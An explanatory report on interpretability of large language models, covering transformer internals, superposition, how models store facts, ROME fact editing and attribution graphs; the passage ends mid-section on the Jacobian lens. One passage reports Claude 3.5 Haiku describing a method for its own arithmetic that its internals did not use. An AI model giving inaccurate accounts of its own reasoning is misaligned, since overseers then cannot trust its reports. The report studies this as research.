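# Fully interpretable representations of large language models: how near they are and what they would be used for

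## What is an interpretable representation of a language model?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. These probabilities depend on billions or trillions of numbers called weights. An automatic training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by making small adjustments as it processes a large body of text. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what the weights do, and an interpretable representation of a model is a description of how the model works that a person can follow.

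Anyone who has a model's files can print every weight and record every intermediate result. On the blog Made of Bugs, Nelson Elhage, an author of several early papers in the field, compares interpreting a model to reverse-engineering a large compiled program without its source code, where every step is visible but the names and algorithms are missing. Chris Olah, another of the field's founders, extends the comparison in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. For ordinary software, a programmer turns a design into source code, and a compiler turns that code into machine instructions. Training produces a finished network directly from an objective, so there is no original source code to recover, and researchers have to find out whether a readable version exists at all.

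### One token through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a stack of layers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a table called the embedding supplies a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. In Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the table has about 160,000 entries and each vector has 7,168 numbers, according to the model card, *Kimi K3*. Moonshot released K3's weights in July 2026, and Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, called it by far the biggest open-weight model of the day. K3 has 93 layers, as does its successor from November 2026, K3.1 Pro.

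The vector for "Barack" is the initial value of that token's residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. Each layer adds two vectors to the stream, one from attention and one from an MLP (multilayer perceptron).

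Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head at position i gives each position j, up to and including i, a weight A_ij. It then adds the sum over j of A_ij · W_O W_V x_j to the residual stream at i, where x_j is the residual stream at position j. The weights A_ij determine where the information comes from, and the matrices W_O and W_V determine what the head copies and in what form. This is how information about "Michelle" could reach the position of "Barack" later in the text.

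The MLP consists of neurons and works on each position separately. Each neuron multiplies the residual stream by its own list of weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a nonlinear function to get a single number, its activation. The simplest nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. (K3's neurons use a more elaborate function with two lists of weights.) The neuron then multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats a neuron as a push in a fixed direction that the context switches on.

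After the last layer, another matrix, called the unembedding, turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. "Obama" gets a high probability. This prediction hardly needs the layers, because the direct path from embedding to unembedding can already encode that "Obama" often follows "Barack", as Elhage and colleagues point out. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

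K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take about 89,000 years to read at one per second. It uses only 104 billion of them on any one token because it is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its MLPs are made up of many small ones, called experts. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) reports that in one such layer, a router scores 896 experts and runs the 16 with the highest scores, each with 3,072 neurons, alongside two shared experts that always run. The 92 layers built this way have roughly 250 million neurons in total, of which about five million run on a given token.

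K3's residual stream also differs from a standard transformer's in a way that matters for interpreting the model. In a standard transformer, the residual stream is the sum of all earlier layers' outputs. K3 groups its layers into eight blocks, and each layer takes a learned, weighted mixture of the blocks' outputs. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) counts at most nine sources to mix at any point. What a late layer receives from an early one therefore depends on the input as well as on the early layer's output.

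Everything in this walk-through is either a weight or an activation. Weights are the numbers that training fixes, and they are the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers that the model computes while it processes a particular input: the residual stream, the neurons' outputs, and the attention pattern. Studying activations can show what the model is representing as it processes a given text, while the weights determine what it could do on texts that nobody has tried yet.

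### Features and neurons

Researchers hope to find features in a model's activations. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this token refers to a famous person". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that features are hard to define satisfactorily, and provisionally assume that they correspond to directions in activation space. The classic example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is approximately the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. If two features with directions W₁ and W₂ are active with strengths x₁ and x₂, the model's state is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂.

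If each neuron stood for one feature, a list of neurons would be a list of features. Some neurons do stand for one feature, but others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. The most famous, in an image model, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a prompt about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron promotes the token "John" in both cases, so its output is simple even though its inputs alone would make it look like a jumble.

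### Five features in two dimensions

The best-known explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions or neurons by letting them overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that this happens in very small networks.

The simplest case in "Toy Models of Superposition" has five features and two dimensions. The input x is a list of five numbers, each usually zero and otherwise between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into two numbers, h = Wx, then estimates the original five as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is an adjustable offset called the bias. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighting errors on important features more heavily.

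When the features are active all the time, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. When they are rarely active (sparse, in the field's term), it keeps all five. If they are also equally important, their directions form a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Neighbouring directions then overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31 and the others by cos 144° ≈ −0.81. With arrows of length one and no bias, the network would read these values before the ReLU:

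| Active features | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only feature 1, at full strength | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Features 1 and 3, both at full strength | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only one feature is active, the errors are easy to correct. The ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, and a negative bias removes the small positive ones. The bias also lowers the true reading, so the trained networks use only a slight bias and lengthen the arrows to compensate. When two features are active, the readings can be badly wrong. In the table's second row, feature 2 has the highest reading even though it is inactive.

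The trade is worthwhile if such collisions are rare enough. Suppose each feature is independently active 5% of the time, the rate at which Elhage and colleagues got their regular pentagon. Then 77% of inputs contain no active feature, 20% contain exactly one, and only about 2% contain two or more. A network that kept two features cleanly and dropped the other three would make an error whenever any of those three was active, which is about 14% of inputs. If all five features were always active, they would collide on every input, and at equal strength the five arrows of the pentagon would sum to zero. Without the ReLU, the network can't filter out the interference, and it never stores more features than it has dimensions, however sparse the features are.

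If the horizontal axis of the pentagon is a neuron, all five features affect its activation. An activation of 0.31 could mean feature 2 at full strength, feature 5 at full strength, or feature 1 at a third of its strength, and the activation alone doesn't distinguish these cases. The information is still there, but in a direction across both dimensions. The same paper tested whether real neurons would behave this way by adding a ReLU to the hidden layer, which made each hidden unit a neuron in the proper sense, and training networks with ten features and five neurons. At low sparsity, some neurons represented a single feature, but as sparsity rose they represented more.

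Superposition would also be useful in large models. K3 has about 35,000 neurons for each of the 7,168 dimensions of its residual stream, and a space of that size has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. However, the people who built the toy networks thought it very unclear what carries over to real ones. Researchers now disagree about whether superposition is what makes real neurons look mixed. Cammarata attributes this to other causes, and Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition only in the residual stream.

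### Circuits and ablation

Features describe what a model represents. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. A very small circuit, also from the 2022 paper, uses two neurons to compute the absolute value of a number as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x = −3, the neurons output 0 and 3, which sum to 3.

Researchers use ablation to check that a part does what they think it does. They remove or overwrite the part and see how the output changes. With the second neuron of the absolute-value circuit deleted, the circuit still gives the right output for positive numbers but outputs 0 for every negative number, as the explanation predicts.

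In a real model the effects are a matter of degree. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports an experiment by Curt Tigges and coauthors on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. For each token, in every layer, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by 2.9%. So most neurons contribute little on any given token. The experiment doesn't show what the 320 neurons do, and the set changes from token to token.

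### An explanation, a catalogue or a replacement

People use "interpretable" for achievements of very different size.

The smallest interpretable representation explains a single output, such as why Llama wrote "John" after a question about a password cracker. It would list the neurons and attention heads that made that token more likely, and researchers could test it by ablating them. The explanation would hold for that prompt and perhaps for similar ones.

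A catalogue of what a model represents lists its neurons or features and labels each one, so that someone can look up whether the model has a feature for, say, insecure code. Even a complete and correct catalogue may not be enough to predict what the model will do, because it leaves out how the neurons or features affect each other.

The largest kind of interpretable representation is a readable account that could be run in place of the model and produce the same behaviour. Such accounts exist for very small transformers. Elhage and colleagues showed in 2021 that a transformer with no layers, just an embedding W_E and an unembedding W_U, is the matrix product W_U W_E. This product is a table with a score for every pair of a current token and a next token, with a high score for "Barack" followed by "Obama", for example. With one layer of attention and no MLP, the model becomes that table plus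 further tables for patterns of the form "A … B C", where an earlier token A changes how likely C is after B.

With K3's vocabulary, an exact table for even the model with no layers would have more than 25 billion entries. Each one makes sense, but nobody could read them all. A useful replacement would therefore also have to be organised, as source code is, so that a reader can find the relevant part and ignore the rest.

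When researchers talk about understanding a model fully, they mean having this readable replacement, which this report will call a "full representation". The goal goes back at least to the 2021 paper "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", which hoped to reverse engineer transformers as a programmer might turn a binary into "human-readable source code". Its results covered models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and it described doing the same for large models as still "a very long way" off. A 2023 essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online journal of the AI company Anthropic's interpretability team, noted that language models have millions of neurons and probably many more features, and asked how anyone could hope to understand so many. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more hopeful, and thought recent breakthroughs had put the field on the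 right track towards a precise "MRI" that would fully reveal a model's inner workings.

Two of the leading teams have since moved away from the goal. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could solve directly and measure. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older aim, arguing that researchers keep finding simpler and more faithful circuits and that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to tell what is going on. A year after DeepMind's announcement, Lindsey (2026) described a similar move at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long worked mainly towards "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks, but now gives more of its effort to research that could help safety work immediately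 or within 18 months.

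## How do language models store what they know?

A language model retains what it learned in training only in its weights, so if it continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", some of those weights must link the tower to the city. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers studying models far smaller than today's largest found roughly where models look up such facts and learned to overwrite single facts, but they couldn't explain how the lookup works. Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that models also store facts in how they arrange their vectors. Experiments on small models have measured how much information a weight can hold.

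### MLP layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that an MLP layer works much like a lookup table. Without its bias terms, the layer computes

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the residual stream at one token and f is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Each row of K is a key, which consists of one neuron's input weights. The matching row of V is a value, the vector that the same neuron adds to the residual stream. The more x resembles a key, the more of the matching value goes into the output. An ordinary table returns one entry, whereas an MLP layer returns a weighted sum of many.

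The team sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles to see what the keys respond to. For each key, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most, and graduate students looked for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as ending in the word "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers responded more to topics, such as television shows. The students saw only the strongest activations, so the experiment does not show what a key contributes when it matches weakly.

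The values were harder to interpret. The team multiplied each one by the output embedding to see which token it promoted most, then compared that token with the actual next token in the example that most strongly activated the corresponding key. The two matched for at most 3.5% of neurons in the upper layers, far above the chance rate of 0.0004%, and for almost none in the lower ten. Single values also rarely determined a layer's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from every value's top token.

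*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a 2026 survey of the field by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, still uses the key-value description, but notes that modern models often add another matrix of input weights, called a gate. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares a model's original keys and values with the output of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into readable parts. It finds little difference in how interpretable they are.

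### From "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris"

On this account, the lookup happens at the token "Tower", before the model has to answer. Early attention layers bring in information about the preceding token, "Eiffel". Neurons whose keys match the combination add their values to the residual stream, which then contains directions for Paris, France, iron and other things associated with the tower.

The model reads out the fact at "in", where it has to predict the next token. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues intervened on the attention between tokens to see when information arrives there. Information from the relation words (here "is in") came first, followed by information from the subject. Attention in the later layers thus copies what the model retrieved at "Tower" to the last position, and the unembedding turns the Paris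 direction into a high score for "Paris".

The full process is more complicated. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add together to favor the correct answer. In the Eiffel Tower example, some parts of the model might promote everything associated with the tower, and others might promote city names in general. "Paris" would win because both would promote it.

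### Tracing a fact and overwriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a test called causal tracing to find where a model retrieves a fact. It runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer, "Seattle".
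3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one layer and one token. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carried information that the answer depends on.

They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6, so the lookup seemed to happen in the middle MLP layers.

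If so, changing the weights of one such layer should change the fact. The team's editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the layer's second matrix W as a store of pairs, in which multiplying W by a key k gives roughly the value v. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, one would first run the model on several short texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and average the neuron activations at the last token. This average is the key k\*. An optimiser then searches for an output v\* that makes the model predict "Rome", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a". Finally, the method replaces W with

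Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C records how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* cancels the denominator and leaves exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is small when k has little in common with k\*. The formula inserts the new pair while changing the old ones as little as possible.

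In tests on 7,500 false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL almost always assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the original, and it did so for 96.4% of reworded prompts. For prompts about similar subjects, it still assigned the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary further training on the new fact lowered that figure to 40.4%. After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, the model described Curie as a physician in various contexts but still described the physicist Robert Millikan as before.

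Edits can succeed at layers where tracing did not locate the fact, so their success does not confirm that tracing found where facts are stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, gets right. Tracing placed many of them outside the layers that people usually edited, yet ROME's average score for establishing the new answer was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%.

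The team then made a version of the editing task as similar to tracing as possible. Tracing results correlated with editing success in this version, but the choice of layer still mattered much more. This is probably because all layers add to the same residual stream, so a strong enough new vector can outweigh the old fact when added at almost any layer. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model stored the original fact, though the edit can still be useful in practice, as a later section discusses.

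### Facts that work in one direction

A ROME edit changes a fact in one direction only. Meng and colleagues point out that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Facts that a model learns in ordinary training can have the same limitation. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't produce A when given B, which researchers call the reversal curse.

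A key-value memory would behave this way. An entry whose key matches the Space Needle and whose value points to Seattle does nothing when the input is about Seattle. The reverse fact needs its own entry, which the model learns only if the training text also states the fact the other way round. Facts about famous landmarks usually appear in both directions, so the problem is easier to see with obscure facts. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, had to train their models on every link in both directions to avoid this problem, at least for large sets of links.

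### Why "Fact Finding" stalled

Neither tracing nor editing explains how the neurons look up a fact. *Fact Finding*, published by a Google DeepMind team in December 2023 (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), investigates this by studying how Pythia 2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion weights, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Athletes' names make a good test because a first name or surname alone usually reveals little about the sport. "Michael" and "Jordan" each belong to many people, so the model has to combine them before it can retrieve "basketball".

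Using ablations, the team isolated five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons in total, that could look up the sports of 1,500 athletes from their name tokens. A linear projection of the layers' output was enough to read off the sport, but how the layers got from the name to the sport remained unclear. The team ruled out the simplest hypothesis, that neurons recognise the full name in a single step, but similar hypotheses always remained, and these were often harder to test.

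In a later post of the series, Google DeepMind's team argued that there may be nothing more to find. If the answers follow no rule, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers doesn't help you work out Donovan Mitchell's team, and no general concepts could serve as meaningful intermediate steps. One could describe a neuron exactly by listing its activations, for example 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, but that list is itself a table of athletes. The network adds up thousands of these tables, which training has adjusted until their totals give the right answers. This explanation is correct, but no shorter or clearer than a list of athletes and their sports.

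This argument fully applies only to pure memorisation, and most real knowledge has some regularity. English plurals usually end in "s", so a model can learn the rule and memorise exceptions such as "children". A name's cultural origin may be a weak clue to an athlete's sport. An explanation could include such rules, but would still have to list the cases where they fail.

The team recommended treating these early layers as a table that turns names into vectors, rather than trying to explain them neuron by neuron. Researchers could then study what the vectors contain and how later layers use them. The team also counted the result as evidence against the goal of reverse-engineering everything in a model.

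### Facts as geometry

In the key-value picture, the vector for an entity can be arbitrary, like a catalogue number, because the MLP weights contain all the facts. In more recent work, Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this associative memory. If Φ(u) is the vector for entity u and W is a matrix of stored links, the score for v following u is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v), which is high only for pairs that occurred together in training. They contrast this with geometric memory, in which the score is Φ(u)ᵀΦ(v). Geometric memory needs no separate matrix of links, because related entities have vectors that point in similar directions.

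One experiment tested which kind of memory models form by having them memorise an artificial graph of up to 50,000 points, in which many separate paths lead out from a centre. The models learned every link and, for 75% of the paths, also learned to name the first step from the centre towards a given end point. They could then name the first step for the remaining paths, in some cases with 100% accuracy. An associative memory would have needed up to ten lookups in a row, with no intermediate steps written down. The models had instead moved the vectors for the end and the first step of each path close together, so that a single comparison was enough to find the answer.

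The same geometry appeared when the team trained a model only on single links. The reason is unclear, as the paper's title states. On tiny graphs, an associative table formed within two training steps, while the geometry took about 100. So far the evidence for this kind of reasoning comes from symbolic tasks like this one, and the team describes results in natural language as mixed.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, studied a case closer to the Eiffel Tower. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations such as "city" or "country". After training, the vector for each subject was approximately a sum of its answers, as if the vector for the Eiffel Tower were

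(Paris, as city) + (France, as country) + (1889, as year of completion) + …

The MLP picked out the part that the question asked for. To confirm this, the team froze the MLP, made up new random facts and calculated subject vectors to encode them. The MLP answered many questions about the new facts correctly, which a table of the old facts could not have done. When the vectors had too few dimensions, 78–84% of the errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, such as "France" when asked for the city.

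Real language models show signs of this structure. The same team trained linear maps to predict the first token of the answer from the residual stream at the subject's last token, using three models and facts from Wikipedia that each model knew. The maps ranked the right token first, out of the whole vocabulary, 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. They worked best about three quarters of the way through the layers, so in these models the sum of answers seems to build up gradually and isn't complete in the embedding. These correlational results show that the answers are present in a form that a linear map can read, but not that the models retrieve them by the same mechanism as the small transformers.

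Geometry makes stored facts easier to read, because one map per relation can extract the answers for thousands of subjects, but it doesn't reduce the number of bits needed to store random facts. Sixteen relations, each a random one-to-one pairing of 4,096 subjects with answers, take about 690,000 bits to store, however the model arranges them. In the one-layer transformers, learning the vectors mainly moved this information from the MLP to the embedding table.

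### How much a weight can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a model can store by training models on facts with a known information content. They generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The employer determined the working city, so the working city added no information. With 67,200 possible dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers, each person's attributes contain about 47 bits, not counting the name. They then used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

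The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per weight, across a range of model sizes and shapes, when each fact occurred 1,000 times in training. When each fact occurred 100 times, they stored 1 bit per weight. Rounding each weight to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight. Mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts stored about 1.3 times less than ordinary models of the same size. When seven eighths of the training tokens came from low-quality text, models stored 20 times less of the useful knowledge when each fact occurred 100 times, although marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two.

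A year later, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained small models on random sequences of tokens, which can only be memorised, and measured how much better than chance each model predicted them. For example, a token drawn from 1,024 equally likely ones carries 10 bits. If a model gives the right token a probability of one half, only 1 bit of uncertainty is left, so the model has memorised the other 9. They made the datasets larger until the total number of memorised bits stopped rising, which gave the model's capacity. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight.

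The two figures come from experiments that measured different things, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual capacity to estimate undisclosed model sizes, treats the higher figure as a refinement of the lower one. Morris and colleagues measured the most information of any kind that a model can hold, even if the model could only continue the exact sequence. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts about people, which appeared in many different wordings and which the model could later use to answer questions. Learning the wordings also takes up some capacity that isn't counted in the 2 bits, so it is unsurprising that the figure for usable facts is lower.

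Multiplying these rates by the size of a large model gives an idea of how much it might store:

| Bits per weight | Measured on | One trillion weights | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Facts seen 100 times | 125 GB | 350 GB |
| 2 | Facts seen 1,000 times | 250 GB | 700 GB |
| 3.6 | Random sequences | 450 GB | 1,260 GB |

At 2 to 3.6 bits each, a trillion weights would hold 2 to 3.6 trillion bits, or 250 to 450 gigabytes. This is best read as an extrapolated upper bound. The models behind the 3.6-bit figure had between 80,000 and 6.9 million weights, so a trillion-weight model is about 146,000 times larger than the largest of them. Real training data also contains many rare facts and a lot of junk, and a useful model needs some of its capacity for grammar, programming and reasoning. As a rough comparison, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and coauthors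 that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion weights.

### A long list of facts

Two trillion bits could store more than 40 billion of the biographies Allen-Zhu and Li used, excluding the names. Even if a real model used only a small part of its capacity for facts like these, a complete account of it would include an enormous list of them. No short algorithm could replace that list, since a birth date doesn't follow from anything else the model has learned. This limits how short a full representation can be, which matters for any standard that rewards short descriptions.

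It also limits what a catalogue of neurons could achieve. K3 has about 250 million neurons, so at 2 bits per weight its capacity would average about 22,000 bits per neuron, counting all its weights. A one-line label holds a few hundred bits, so the catalogue could omit most of the stored detail even if every label were accurate.

A long list can still be readable if it is well organised, as a telephone directory is. The linear maps that Ravfogel and colleagues found would help, because someone could use them to look up one relation for one subject without reading the rest. Such a directory would cover what the model has memorised, but it would not explain how the model selects and combines facts to answer a question. A short algorithm may well exist for that part.

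## How do models use what they know when answering?

A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas has to work out that the state is Texas before it can look up the capital. Researchers have found intermediate steps like this inside commercial models and changed the models' answers by editing those steps. They can explain a few small computations from start to finish, but for most prompts they can explain only parts of the computation. They know more about which intermediate results a model computes than about how it computes them.

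### Induction heads

The simplest circuit that researchers understand well repeats text from earlier in the prompt. Suppose a story introduces a character named Marla Quent, a name that never occurred in training, and each half of the name is one token. When "Marla" appears again, the model can't get the surname from its weights, but it can still predict "Quent" using two attention heads in different layers.

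Suppose a text contains "Marla Quent" and later repeats "Marla". At the first "Quent", a head in an early layer attends to the previous token and adds information about it to the residual stream, so this position now carries information about both "Quent" and the "Marla" before it. At the second "Marla", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, attends to any position marked as following "Marla" and copies the token there, which raises the score of "Quent". A single layer can't do this, because at the first layer each position carries information only about its own token.

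In 2021, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models without MLPs and confirmed the algorithm from the weights. When they multiplied together the matrices through which the two heads interact, the product mostly gave high scores to matching tokens. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues later found induction heads in much larger models too (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). The heads usually form in a short window early in training, just as the model becomes much better at using earlier text. Ablating them in small models removed much of that ability, but the evidence for large models was only correlational.

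### How to draw an attribution graph

An induction head treats all tokens alike, so a short description covers everything it does. But answering a question about Dallas depends on particular facts and on many neurons in many layers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied such computations in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by drawing attribution graphs. An attribution graph shows, for one prompt and one output token, which features contributed to which others and to the output.

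The team first replaced the model's MLPs with a transcoder, a readable substitute that approximates them using 30 million features, few of which are active at once. They ran the prompt and added the transcoder's errors as separate terms, so the result matched the original model exactly. They also fixed the attention patterns at their values from this run. Each feature's input then becomes a sum of contributions from other components. If feature s has activation a_s, and its output reaches feature t with weight w_st, the edge from s to t has strength a_s · w_st. Finally, the team deleted features with little influence on the output and grouped similar ones by hand, such as several related to Texas.

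The graph is only a hypothesis, because the substitute could reach the right answer through different steps than the original model does. To test it, the team suppressed or added the relevant features in the original model and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

### Dallas, a rabbit and 36 + 59

On the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had an edge from Dallas to a group of Texas features. The word "capital" activated another group, which promotes the names of capitals. Both groups fed into features that promote "Austin". When the team replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also had a weaker edge directly from Dallas to Austin, so a remembered association contributed alongside the two-step inference. Chughtai and colleagues had found that separate contributions also add up in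 simple factual recall.

Another prompt asked for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku ended its second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" made the line end in "habit", and adding "green" instead made the model write a different line that led up to "green". A model that produces one token at a time can evidently choose a word several tokens ahead and write towards it.

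For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku instead described the school method of carrying the one. So people can't rely on a model's own account of how it computes something.

These examples are among the successes. The team estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The estimate is the team's own judgement, and nobody has checked it against an independent standard.

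### Counting along a curve

Some computations look complicated in an attribution graph because features are the wrong units for describing them. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width, such as an old plain-text file. To predict a line break, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains, how long the earlier lines were and whether the next word will fit.

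A feature dictionary describes the character count with features that each respond to a certain range of counts. The team found that these features lie along a single smooth curve, which winds through about six dimensions of the residual stream. Counts have similar vectors only when they are close together. The line width lies on a similar curve. Certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that they attend most strongly when the count is slightly below the width. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a fairly precise estimate of the space left on the line.

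The model represents the length of the next word and the remaining space along nearly perpendicular directions, so one linear boundary separates "fits" from "doesn't fit". This is a complete and fairly short algorithm. A description in terms of separate features would also be correct, but it would need many features and edges to describe a single rotation.

### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

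Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three Llama models with up to eight billion weights do the same sum differently when it appears in a word problem or a line of Python. They built on a finding by Nikankin and colleagues that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range or with a certain remainder after division, and the right answer is the one that most of them promote.

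For each format, the team ranked neurons by how much the output changed when they replaced a neuron's activation with its value from a different problem. The three rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. In the second half of the largest model, the team set all neurons outside the shared group to their average activations. With roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer left unchanged, the correct answer kept nearly all of its score in addition and subtraction. Ablating only the shared neurons quickly destroyed that score. The team left attention and the first half of the model intact throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how the numbers get to these neurons.

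The team also collected problems that a model solved in one format but got wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit and differ only in how they activate it. However, both runs involved the same numbers, so the copied activations already contained the right answer. The result shows that later layers can use the answer in either format, but it doesn't explain why the failed run didn't compute it. Also, on average, only 31% of the neurons fit the same heuristics in all three formats.

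### The Jacobian lens

Drawing and checking an attribution graph takes a lot of work for each prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which takes much less work and shows intermediate results but not the steps between them. For each token in the vocabulary, it finds the direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later.

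Suppose someone changes the residual stream very slightly at layer ℓ and token t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer stream at t and at every later token t′. For very small changes, the effect is proportional to the cause, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. The lens averages this matrix over many texts and positions:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over texts, t and t′ ≥ t

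The Anthropic team used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, although ten already gave good results. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's own final steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

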